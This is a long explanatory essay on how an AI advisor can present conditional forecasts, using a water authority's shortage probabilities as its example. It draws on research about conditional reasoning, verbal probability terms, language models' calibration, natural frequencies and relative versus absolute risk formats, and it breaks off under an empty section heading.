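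The Reserve Bank of Australia concedes in its *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* that the date came to dominate how people understood the guidance, and that it could have done more to stress the conditions. Better wording would have solved only part of the problem, because the bank also misjudged how soon the conditions would be met.

People who don't notice that a new forecast assumes a different scenario will think the experts have reversed themselves. Kreps and Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans and found that reversals in COVID-19 projections may reduce trust in science. It is less clear that confusion during the pandemic reduced trust overall. In *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*, McCabe and Donnelly (2023) found that Britons rated modelling as more reliable during the pandemic than before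 it, though respondents had to recall their earlier opinion.

### Why readers lose the condition

Careless reporting is only part of the reason forecasts lose their conditions. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. The probability of both events can't be higher than that of the suspension, because the suspension happens whenever both do.

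Tversky and Kahneman published the result in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), along with a similar one. Students thought a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America was less likely than such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. The invasion and the earthquake each supply a reason for what follows, which makes the whole story more believable. A forecast's condition can have the same effect. "The spring is dry, the board votes against restrictions, and the taps run dry in August" is easier to picture than "a shortage", and may therefore seem more likely.

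Imagining something can also make people more confident that it will happen. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (Derek Koehler, 1991) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election rated his chances higher than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. Koehler argues that people have to treat a hypothesis as true for a moment in order to consider it. They then interpret the evidence in its light, and alternatives come to mind less easily. A reader who considers "if the summer is dry" does the same thing, and may become more convinced that the summer will be dry.

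The effect has limits. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, showed 1,654 American parents two climate futures for 2050, one with strong climate policies and one without. Some read a factual report, while others read AI-written letters from a future stranger or from their own child as an adult. The letters made the strong-policy future seem less likely than the report did, perhaps because they made it sound too good. This result was exploratory, and the analysis left out parents who hadn't opened both futures. It kept 659 who read the report but only 480 who read their child's letters, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

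Few studies directly test whether readers of a projection keep its condition in mind. In *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures*, Craig, Taylor and colleagues (2025) examined 17 reviews of risk communication research, most of them about health, and noted that few studies examine how people understand future climate information.

The closest evidence comes from the psychology of reasoning. *Understanding Conditionals in the East* describes a 2010 experiment by Guy Politzer and colleagues, in which people judged statements such as "if the chip is square, it is black" about a randomly drawn chip. More than 60% gave the correct conditional probability, and about 15% gave the probability that the chip was both square and black. When the chip turned out not to be square, more than half said the statement was neither true nor false, but 28% called it false. When the same sentence was a bet, only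 10% said the bet was lost. Critics who say that Imperial was wrong because half a million Britons didn't die are making the same mistake as the people who called the statement false.

People may do better outside the laboratory. The same paper notes that nobody gives the "and" answer for everyday statements such as those about global warming. But *Abductive, Causal, and Counterfactual Conditionals Under Incomplete Probabilistic Knowledge* (2017) reports on tasks in which some of the information was hidden. Of 1,440 responses, 32.1% fitted the conditional reading and 29.9% fitted the "and" reading. A water forecast has an everyday subject and incomplete information, so either result might apply.

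### What the advisor can do about it

An advisor can state the probability of the condition next to the forecast. Modellers seldom do. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* notes that projections usually give the probability of an outcome under certain conditions but not the probability of the conditions. There is often a good reason for this, since epidemic modellers don't know what politicians will decide. The weather is different, and the water authority's advisor already has a number for it:

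> There is a 30% chance of a dry summer. If it is dry, the chance of an emergency shortage is 40% with restrictions from May to September and 60% without.

No experiment has shown that the first sentence prevents the error, but it gives readers the information they need to avoid it. The condition's probability should be a number in its own sentence, because Ferguson and colleagues' "(unlikely)" was easy to miss. A tanker company would want to know the probability of the board's vote, but the advisor shouldn't give that number to the board itself, because it wouldn't help the members and might look like pressure.

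The advisor should also always show at least two branches, since a lone figure gives no sign that it depends on anything. Koehler's review supports this indirectly, because explaining why the opposite might happen reduced the effect of imagining one outcome. But two vivid stories can make things worse. *Forecasting* (2020), a large survey of the field, describes experiments in which people adjusted a model's sales forecasts after reading optimistic or pessimistic scenarios. In a follow-up, people who read one kind and then the other made more extreme forecasts than people who read only one. The safest approach is probably to describe each branch briefly, in matching words and with its number. (The layout is a separate question.)

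The condition belongs in the headline sentence, because readers may see only that sentence. Full Fact's *How media reporting of modelling has shaped our understanding of the pandemic* (2021) cites Fiona Fox of the Science Media Centre, which runs press briefings for scientists, as saying that sub-editors often pick out the bigger number after the science journalist has gone home. People then share the headline without the article. In March 2020 the *Sun*'s headline was that 260,000 would die "without drastic measures", and in October the *Telegraph*'s was that the toll "could hit 85,000" in a second wave. A reader who saw only the *Sun*'s headline would still have known that the number depended on what the government did. A disclaimer elsewhere is a poor substitute. The British government's modelling group called some of its scenarios "neither forecasts nor predictions", yet gave others a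 "prediction interval", a technical term that most readers would misunderstand.

Finally, the advisor should say what would void the forecast. *Visual preferences for communicating modelling* reports that some of the people who explained COVID-19 models to officials did this by naming what would stop the outcome from happening, but the study did not test their methods. Politzer's results suggest borrowing the language of betting, because people readily accept that a bet can be void. For the authority, the advisor could write, "The 25% forecast is void if the board imposes restrictions before 30 September." If the board does so in July and no shortage follows, nobody should count the 25% as a false alarm. A wet June, by contrast, would make the forecast out of date, and the advisor should issue a new one for the same branch.

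An advisor that forecasts well in summers with restrictions may still be wrong about summers without them. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) shows that two sets of projections can be equally accurate about what happened but have different errors for the scenarios that didn't happen.

If someone asks the AI for a one-line summary, it should shorten everything except the conditions:

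> The chance of an emergency water shortage this summer is 15.5% if the board restricts use from May to September and 25% if it imposes no restrictions.

An AI advisor can't give a board member a single probability of an emergency, even if the member insists, because the probability depends on how the board votes. It can tell a reporter that the chance is about 20% if this board votes as earlier ones did (397 emergencies in 2,000 summers), and it should keep that "if" in the same sentence as the number.

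## Choosing words, percentages or counts

An advisor whose readers dislike numbers might tell the board that a shortage is "unlikely" with restrictions and "possible" without them. This wording keeps the conditions but changes the forecast. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that asked laypeople to put numbers on such terms. The average answers were 18% for "unlikely" and 43% for "possible", so a typical board member would think that restrictions cut the risk by about 25 percentage points. The advisor's own figures are 15.5% and 25%, a difference of 9.5 points.

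### How much a word's meaning varies

Verbal probabilities are words or phrases used in place of numbers. The best case for using them is that their average meanings are fairly stable across studies. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) compiled 20 studies of 52 expressions, with respondents who were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the average meaning changed only modestly from study to study, which suggested that the words might serve as a code for numbers. The exception was "possible", which some people use for anything they can't rule out, even if its probability is near zero, and others use for a probability close to 50%. Hardly anyone uses it to mean its average of about 40%.

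A stable average doesn't help much in predicting how a particular reader will interpret a word, though. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, individual answers ranged from 0% to 80% for "rare", from 0% to 85% for "unlikely" and from 10% to 100% for "common". Only four studies reported such ranges, and some of the oddest answers probably came from people who misread the question, so typical disagreements must be smaller. Even so, two board members could agree that a shortage is "unlikely" and vote on that basis without ever learning that one meant 5% and the other 35%.

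Organizations usually respond by defining their words. The IPCC, for example, uses "unlikely" for probabilities up to 33% and "about as likely as not" for those between 33% and 66%. On that scale the water authority's 15.5% and 25% are both "unlikely", and the dry-summer figures of 40% and 60% are both "about as likely as not". The European Commission's 1998 guideline for medicine leaflets calls anything that affects at least one patient in ten "very common", so all four figures would get the same label. Even a board member who had memorized either scale could not tell from these words what effect restrictions have.

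Most readers haven't memorized the official definitions of probability words. David Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) on people in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that readers took the probabilities to be closer to 50% than the panel meant. Printing the numerical range beside each word brought their answers closer to the official meaning. Another remedy is to find out how people already use each word and define it to match. Ho, Budescu and colleagues found in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017) that readers understood word lists based on such evidence better than the lists of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. Still, any short list will use the same word for some quite different probabilities.

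Describing a drug's side effects in words can lead people to greatly overestimate the risk. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter et al., 2014) pooled ten randomized trials of medicine leaflets that described side effects either in the European Commission's terms, such as "common" and "rare", or in numbers. People who read "common" estimated the risk about 35 percentage points higher than people who read the number. For "rare", which the Commission uses for risks below 1 in 1,000, the gap was about 10 points. People who read numbers were also more satisfied with the leaflet and more willing to take the drug.

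The evidence that words exaggerate a risk is limited. The trials tested one official vocabulary, which gives everyday words very small values ("common" starts at 1%), and two British research groups ran all of them, mostly with made-up scenarios. Words can also understate a risk, as an advisor probably would by calling a 60% risk "possible". The finding that readers use their own meaning of a word and ignore the official one should still apply in other settings. Better words may not exist for small risks, since in one study that Büchter and colleagues cite, patients took even "almost never" to mean 9.9% on average.

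Numbers reduced the communication error but did not remove it. In the trials that reported accuracy, only 9% to 50% of the people who had just read a number could state the probability correctly, and the rest also tended to overestimate it. Some may have had trouble with percentages, and others may have thought their own risk was above average.

In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues tabulated, most people wanted numbers, alone or with words. This is evidence against a common excuse for avoiding numbers, that readers don't want them.

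### Whether a number sounds too certain

Intelligence agencies object to percentages for a different reason, usually that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages". In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) derived predictions from this objection. If numbers create an illusion of rigor, decision makers who see them should support risky proposals more readily, react more strongly to whatever the estimate implies, or feel less need for further information.

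They ran survey experiments on 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Those who read numbers were less willing to support the proposed actions and more willing to gather information first, which is roughly the opposite of what the agencies feared. We can't tell from the experiments whether the extra caution led to better decisions. But the result makes sense, because a number shows how likely a plan is to fail, which a phrase can hide. When General Stanley McChrystal asked for 40,000 more troops in Afghanistan in 2009, he said the plan offered "the best prospect for success", which can be true of a plan that will probably fail. Similarly, an advisor that tells the water board only that restrictions offer the best chance of avoiding a shortage leaves out how likely a shortage would still be.

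The second half of the study, however, found that when people had to estimate probabilities themselves, expressing them as numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among the poorest judges. This is a reason to check an advisor's calibration before trusting its percentages, and to be careful about asking board members for their own. The overconfidence may be fairly easy to fix. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a later study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

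### What language models mean by "likely"

A further risk with an AI advisor is that the same word may correspond to different numbers for the model and its reader. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on this. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found that models follow human usage closely. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, judged models unreliable at putting probabilities into words. The two studies gave models different tasks and mostly tested different models.

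| | Petridis and colleagues | Cerda-Mardini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Read a word and give a number | Read a set of numbers and choose a phrase |
| Possible answers | Any whole number from 0 to 100 | Seven phrases for likelihood and seven for uncertainty |
| Setting | None | Floods, cancer, drug reactions, gambling, restaurants, northern lights |
| What counts as good | Agreement with average human answers | Stronger phrases for higher values |
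| Models | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; GPT-4o (full and mini), GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and its updates 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5, the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4, and GPT-OSS 20B; Gemma 4 8B and 26B; Llama 3 8B; Mistral 7B; Qwen 14B | GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 mini; Qwen3 4B and 32B; DeepSeek-R1 7B; Llama 3 8B; Mistral 7B; Olmo 3 7B; Gemma 3 4B |

Petridis and colleagues asked each model ten times what probability each of eleven expressions conveys, then compared the answers with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost identical numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% and people at about 37%. The models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people did for most of the other expressions, including "unlikely". If a model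 chooses words the way it reads them, a reader told that a shortage is "unlikely" will infer a lower probability than the model estimated and worry too little about it.

Each model also turned a number into a word and then, in a fresh query, turned the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points, nearly half of the 9.5 points that separate the water authority's two options. Claude Opus 4.5 was off by an average of 6.6 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 15. Four of the smaller models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time, which gives an average error of 25.

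Cerda-Mardini and colleagues gave nine language models 100 simulated forecasts, with probabilities from 5% to 95% and varying firmness. For each forecast, the model read 100 sampled values and chose one phrase for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for the uncertainty. Most models usually chose the same phrase when given the same forecast again. The study's calibration score measures whether a model keeps its stronger phrases for higher values, not whether the forecasts match events, and it falls when a model never uses some of the phrases. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1, the two Qwen3 models 0.78 and 0.70, and the other six between 0.18 and 0.57. Stating the probability in the prompt didn't help, so the difficulty lay in choosing the phrase.

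The results are consistent for the three models that appear in both studies. GPT-5.4 did well on both tasks, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did badly on both. Six of the nine models in the less favorable study are small open ones, which probably explains most of the apparent conflict between the studies. A large model seems to use likelihood words about as well as people do, which isn't good enough for a board that needs to tell 15.5% from 25%.

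None of the nine models described uncertainty well. They nearly always chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", and even GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, or 0.57 with a different measure of spread. This may be partly due to the test, because all its forecasts were fairly firm. Even the vaguest forecast for a probability near 50% put 95% of its values between about 36% and 64%, yet a model lost points if it never called this "completely uncertain". Still, the board learns very little about how firm a forecast is when an AI advisor calls it "somewhat certain".

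The wording can also depend on things other than the probability. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and others showing that models assign the same phrase a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they believe, and that this bias is much larger in models than in people. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a medical study in which models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a reader most needs the number.

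Software might choose better words to express confidence. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat a hedge such as "probably" as a range of readings instead of a single value. Their system estimates how confident an answer should sound, looks up the hedges whose range of readings fits best, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% on question-answering tests. However, other language models stood in for the readers, and the system estimated confidence that an answer was correct, not that an event would happen. Even a well-chosen hedge leaves a range of readings, so an advisor that already has a number has little reason to replace it with words.

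### Working out a probability from counts

Percentages are hard to combine, a problem doctors face with screening tests. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard example in which 1% of women who attend a routine screening have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without cancer has a 9.6% chance. The problem is to work out how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer.

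Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. It divides the probability of having cancer and testing positive by the overall probability of testing positive:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The answer is about 7.8%. In earlier studies most physicians said 70% to 80%.

The same problem is much easier in counts. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also test positive. The reader only has to add 80 and 950 to see that 80 of the 1,030 women who test positive have cancer, which is 7.8% again.

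Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies because they are the numbers someone would get by tallying cases in a population. The counts have to keep the size of each group visible. From "80 of 100" and "950 of 9,900", a reader can see that healthy women vastly outnumber the others. The percentages "80%" and "9.6%" omit the group sizes, and rewriting them as "80 in 100" and "9.6 in 100" doesn't restore them.

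Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage introduced the idea in 1995, and many experiments have reproduced their result. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| People tested | With percentages | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants (1995) | 16% | 46% |
| Average in a later meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |
| Executives and business students | 19.7% | 38.8% |
| Medical students reading text | 6% | 42% |
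| Medical students reading a tree diagram | 22% | 60% |

The first and third rows come from *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015). The researchers gave 181 executives and 259 students business problems, such as working out which of two suppliers a defective part came from. Having heard of Bayes' rule made no difference to the results. The meta-analysis is by McDowell and Jacobs, and Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) quote its figures in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*.

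The last two rows are from Binder and colleagues, who tested 111 medical students. Their tree starts with all 10,000 women, branches into those with and without cancer, and branches again by test result. Students who answered correctly were also faster with a tree of counts, taking a median of just under three minutes, compared with ten minutes for percentages in text.

### Why counts help, and why most people still fail

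Gigerenzer and Hoffrage offered an evolutionary explanation for why people handle counts better than percentages. For most of human history, they argued, people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, and percentages are a recent invention. Critics who favor the nested-sets account think counts help only because they make it clear which group is part of which.

*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews three decades of argument between the two sides. Some of the evidence favors the critics. Experiments found no sign that realistic figures in a diagram help more than abstract ones, though they should if the mind is tuned to countable objects. Diagrams helped when they clarified group membership that the text had obscured. In another experiment, people gave better answers when the question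 led them to work out first the part and then the whole, even without natural frequencies.

The two sides have since moved closer together. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage point out that they had already mentioned both the simpler arithmetic and the structure of the groups in their original paper. Fenwick and colleagues think neither account explains why some people succeed with percentages, and suggest that people learn several methods and pick among them. An advisor doesn't need to decide which account is right, because both imply that it should show the part and the whole together.

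Counts aren't always better than percentages. When people were asked how likely two things were to happen together, such as having cancer and testing positive, they did better with percentages than with counts in three of five displays. Those displays already contained the answer as a percentage, while people given counts had to find the right ones and combine them.

The table also shows that most people fail even with counts. Weber and colleagues asked 180 university students, most of them training to teach mathematics, to write down their working. In about half of the problems given in counts, the students converted the counts to percentages before calculating. They got 9% of those problems right, compared with 61% when they stayed with counts. Some of this gap might reflect ability, because the students chose their own method. But the strongest group, who did far better overall, were no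 more likely than the rest to use counts. Weber and colleagues blame school, where years of practice make percentages seem like the only proper method.

The wording of a problem also affects how accurately people answer it. Fenwick and colleagues cite one group of researchers who raised accuracy from about 5% to over 40% by rewriting the text, without adding a diagram. Another group found that nearly everyone who got the answer wrong had copied a number straight from the problem, such as the size of the whole population.

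### What is left when the AI does the arithmetic

In all these experiments, people had to work out the probability themselves. An AI advisor can do that for them. It can tell a patient with a positive mammogram that her chance of cancer is 7.8%, and it can give the water board a probability without the board having to apply Bayes' rule. The 4% and 24% results therefore don't show that "25 of 100 summers" is easier to understand than "25%".

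The closest evidence comes from a study by Kunzelmann and colleagues, as described by Fenwick and colleagues. Advanced medical students had to find the right number in diagrams that already contained all the relevant ones. They succeeded 70% to 73% of the time with percentages and 80% of the time with counts. In a study by Binder and colleagues, students had to calculate the answer, and counts led by 36 to 38 percentage points. The comparison is rough, because the students and the diagrams differed, and the researchers credit medical training for the high scores with percentages. Still, it suggests that counts lose most of their advantage once someone else has done the calculation. The remaining errors are about which probability the reader is looking at and what is being counted.

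### Swapping the two halves of a conditional

In the water authority's record, 199 of the 620 summers with restrictions had an emergency shortage, so P(shortage | restrictions) is 32%. There were 397 emergencies in all, and 199 of them fell in summers with restrictions, so P(restrictions | shortage) is 50%. A newspaper could truthfully report that half of all emergencies happened under restrictions, and many readers would conclude that restrictions carry a 50% risk of an emergency.

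Psychologists have known about this mistake for decades. Hoffrage and colleagues recall Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that people asked for the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence instead gave the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis. This confusion probably explains why the physicians put the chance of cancer at 70% to 80%, close to the 80% of women with cancer who test positive.

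Mistakes of this kind can do serious harm. Weber and colleagues mention Sally Clark, an English solicitor convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. An expert witness had told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. The figure was badly wrong because it treated the two deaths as independent. But even a correct figure would have been the probability of two cot deaths in such a family, which is easily mistaken for the probability that the mother is innocent. Calculating the probability of innocence would also require the probability that a mother murders two babies, which is tiny too. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's conviction in 2003.

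Counts make it easier to notice when a conditional probability has been confused with its reverse. "32%" and "50%" look like two estimates of the same thing, whereas "199 of the 620 summers with restrictions" and "199 of the 397 emergencies" show the same 199 summers as part of two groups. In experiments that Fenwick and colleagues review, people also answered better when the question repeated the correct group. An advisor that uses percentages can likewise name the group first: "Of the summers with restrictions, 32% had an emergency."

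The board needs the effect forecast, which is 15.5%. Neither of the other two percentages is that forecast, and counts from the record would only make the wrong comparison clearer.

### What the percentage counts

For their 2005 paper *"A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow"*, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. The meteorological answer is that it rains on 3 of every 10 days that follow conditions like today's. A majority chose this answer only in New York. People in the four European cities preferred "30% of the time", followed by "30% of the area".

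A probability's reference class is the set of cases it refers to. For a 30% chance of rain, those cases are days, but the Europeans were thinking of hours or square kilometres. New Yorkers had heard percentage forecasts for decades, so familiarity may explain their better answers, but forecasters had seldom told anyone what the 30% referred to. A reader who mistakes the reference class can make poor decisions even when the number is accurate. For example, someone who thinks the forecast means it will certainly rain for 30% of the day will carry an umbrella every time.

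"A 25% chance of a shortage" also leaves unclear what the percentage refers to. A resident might think that a quarter of households will lose their supply, or that the taps will be dry for a quarter of the summer. The advisor's forecast means that out of 100 summers like this one, with no restrictions, about 25 would bring an emergency somewhere in the authority's area. "Like this one" needs explaining too, because the chance depends on the reference class. It is 25% for all summers and 60% for dry summers.

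Stating the forecast as a count forces the advisor to name the class, which may be the best reason to use counts for a finished probability. But a count can also make an estimate look like an observation. "In 2,000 summers without restrictions, there were 500 emergencies" sounds like a record of past summers, but the authority has never seen those summers. The 500 is what the advisor would expect if nobody had restricted water in any of them. Weber and colleagues distinguish expected frequencies from frequencies that somebody has counted, and an effect forecast is always at least partly an expected frequency. The advisor should therefore write "would be" rather than "were" and call the numbers estimates.

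### Which format to use

When the advisor has already worked out a probability, it should give a percentage for each branch and say once, in a full sentence, what it is a percentage of. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on conditional forecasts, but it avoids the worst of the errors above and matches what most readers say they want.

The advisor should switch to counts when readers have to combine probabilities, check its arithmetic or tell a conditional from its reverse. A board member who asks where the 25% comes from, for example, will probably find a tally of emergencies in dry and normal summers easier than a weighted average. Both options should use the same total number of summers, so that readers can compare them directly. (Whether to stress the absolute or the relative difference is a separate choice.)

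Words alone can't convey the probability. If the authority's house style requires a verbal label, the number should come first, as in "25% (unlikely)". This order is a judgment based on the climate experiments, where adding numbers to words helped, and on a single drug trial, where adding words to numbers seemed to weaken the numbers' effect.

Words are still useful for direction. "Restrictions would make a shortage less likely" is true and hard to misread, although it could describe a drop from 90% to 40% as easily as one from 15% to 10%. An advisor that trusts its view of the direction but not of the size should say that, and add that it has no reliable figure. In the authority's case it does have figures:

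> Out of 1,000 summers like this one, an emergency shortage would occur in about 155 (15.5%) if the board restricts water use from May to September, and in about 250 (25%) if it imposes no restrictions. These are estimates, not records of past summers.

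## Comparing options side by side: evidence from medicine

Once the board has both probabilities, someone will ask how much difference restrictions make. Patients often ask doctors a similar question about drugs. A patient's chances with and without a drug are a two-branch forecast, and because drug trials usually assign treatment at random, the numbers are also effect forecasts. Medical researchers have spent decades testing how to present such pairs of numbers.

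### Three ways to state one difference

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review of 35 studies, illustrates the standard ways to compare two risks with an osteoporosis drug. Over three years, 10% of untreated people broke a hip, compared with 5% of people who took the drug. The absolute difference is one risk minus the other, here 5 percentage points. The relative difference is the absolute difference divided by the larger risk, here 5/10, or 50%. The number needed to treat is how many people would have to take the drug for one more to avoid a hip fracture. It equals 1 divided by the absolute difference, here 1/0.05, or 20.

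The same arithmetic works for the water authority, with summers in place of patients:

| Type of summer | Chance of shortage without restrictions | Chance with restrictions | Absolute difference | Relative difference | Restricted summers per emergency avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 15.5% | 9.5 points | 38% | 10.5 |
| Dry | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 33% | 5 |
| Normal | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 50% | 20 |

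The choice in the first row can sound better or worse depending on how the effect is described. "Restrictions cut the risk of a shortage by 38%" makes a strong case for them. "Restrictions lower the risk by 9.5 percentage points" makes the effect sound modest. "We would have to restrict water in ten or eleven summers to prevent one emergency" suggests a lot of brown lawns for little benefit. It would also be correct to say that going without restrictions raises the risk by 61%, because 9.5 is 61% of 15.5.

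The other two rows show a worse problem with relative differences. Restrictions prevent 20 emergencies per 100 dry summers and only 5 per 100 normal ones, so a board that can tolerate only a few restricted summers would prevent more emergencies by using them in dry years. But because restrictions cut the risk by half in normal summers and by only a third in dry ones, a board that sees only the relative differences might save them for normal years. Relative differences leave out how large the risk was to begin with, so even a cut from two in a million to one in a million counts as halving the risk.

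The number needed to treat is useful here only for weighing costs. If avoiding emergencies is the only benefit of restrictions, they pay off on average when an emergency would cost the area more than 10.5 times as much as a summer of restrictions. The advisor can state this comparison in one sentence, so nobody has to interpret the 10.5 on its own.

### What each version does to people's choices

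The clearest demonstration comes from Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*. They asked 2,978 people, mostly in North America and Norway, to imagine that a doctor had offered them statins for high cholesterol, at $50 a month. Participants first rated how bad it would be to get heart disease, to pay the money and to take a pill every day. Each then saw the benefit in one of six formats, chosen at random, and decided whether to take the statins. Every format was based on the same facts. The risk of heart disease over ten years was 6%, and statins reduced it by 30%, to 4.2%. The absolute difference is 1.8 percentage points, and the number needed to treat is about 56.

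Of the people who saw the relative figure, 74% chose statins, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that saw absolute figures. In all six groups, people who minded heart disease more, or the cost and the pills less, were more likely to choose statins, as they should be. But the relative figure raised the share choosing statins by about 20 percentage points whether people's values leaned for or against treatment, so it didn't only affect people who were undecided.

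The participants were well-educated volunteers (63% had at least 17 years of schooling) making a hypothetical decision. The trial doesn't show whether 74% or 53% was the right share. But every format gave the same facts, so at least one must have led many people to a choice they wouldn't have made with another.

Asking readers which format they prefer does not protect them from distortion. When Carling and colleagues showed participants all six formats at the end of the study, 31% preferred natural frequencies, 30% preferred the relative figure, and only 5% preferred the absolute difference.

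Cochrane pooled the earlier experiments. The table gives its results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individual answers vary. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A positive number means the format named first scored higher.

| Comparison | Understanding | How large the benefit seemed | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative against absolute difference | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
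| Relative difference against number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute difference against number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The first row matters most. People found relative differences much more persuasive than absolute ones, but better understanding probably isn't why, since they understood the two about equally well. The estimate for understanding is rough enough that a moderate difference in either direction would fit the data. The effect on persuasion was as strong among health professionals as among everyone else. People understood the number needed to treat least well, which is a reason to keep it out of the headline.

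The newest and largest review comes from Making Numbers Meaningful, a project led by Jessica Ancker at Vanderbilt University. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher et al., 2025) covers 205 findings from 101 studies on how people react to a difference between two probabilities. It rates the evidence that relative differences have a persuasive effect as strong, a grade the project gave only if at least two credible findings agreed. Of 17 findings, 14 showed this effect and the other three showed no significant effect.

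The effect also appeared when people saw the relative difference together with other figures. Many guides to honest communication recommend this combination, which is better than giving the relative difference alone but doesn't seem to remove the effect. An advisor that wants to leave the choice to the board should therefore not volunteer the 38% relative difference. This withholds no information, because members can calculate it from the two probabilities, 25% and 15.5%. If a member asks for it, the advisor should give it in the same sentence as those probabilities.

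Stories and social pressure have a similar effect. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that people are more likely to choose a treatment after reading about someone who benefited from it, or after learning that most people like them chose it. In one experiment, people tended to pick the treatment with the best chance of success, but fewer did so when the researchers added anecdotes. A language model can easily write something similar, such as "In 2019 a neighbouring authority waited too long, and families queued at standpipes." Even if this were true, it would favour one branch for reasons unrelated to its probability.

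### What helps people understand the difference

There is much less evidence about comprehension. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) includes only 53 findings, from 35 studies, on whether people can identify, rank or calculate differences. It rates only two conclusions "strong", both about calculation. People calculate differences more accurately from "25 in 100" than from percentages or "1 in 4", and they do better with numbers and a chart together than with either alone. The second result comes from three studies by the same team, and it may hold only for people who read charts well.

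An AI advisor gains little from either result, because it can do the subtraction for its readers, as the same review recommends.

In two studies, people were better at picking the most effective of several treatments when they saw relative reductions, although two other studies favoured formats that included the absolute reduction. People were better at working out the size of a reduction when they saw a pair of percentages. Benda and colleagues rate both results as weak. If the water authority were choosing among a hosepipe ban, a ban on industrial use and no ban, the advisor could sort the options by their chance of a shortage instead of listing relative cuts. This would also help the authority identify the most effective option, without making any of them look more effective than it is.

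The fullest practical advice is in two papers by experts on patient decision aids, the leaflets and websites that help people choose between treatments. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) reports that people whose decision aid included numerical estimates were 1.7 times as likely to judge their risks accurately as people who got no numbers. It recommends stating the absolute risk under each option and, if possible, the absolute difference between them. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) updates the advice. Both papers are expert consensus, not systematic reviews, and some of their recommendations have more evidence behind them than others.

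Evidence on drug side effects supports stating both risks in full. People worried less when they saw a starting risk plus an increase ("10 in 100, and 3 more with the drug") than when they saw the two total risks ("10 in 100" and "13 in 100"). Benda and colleagues call this evidence moderate. "A 15.5% chance, plus 9.5 points if we do nothing" might likewise alarm a board less than "15.5% or 25%".

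### Denominators and time spans

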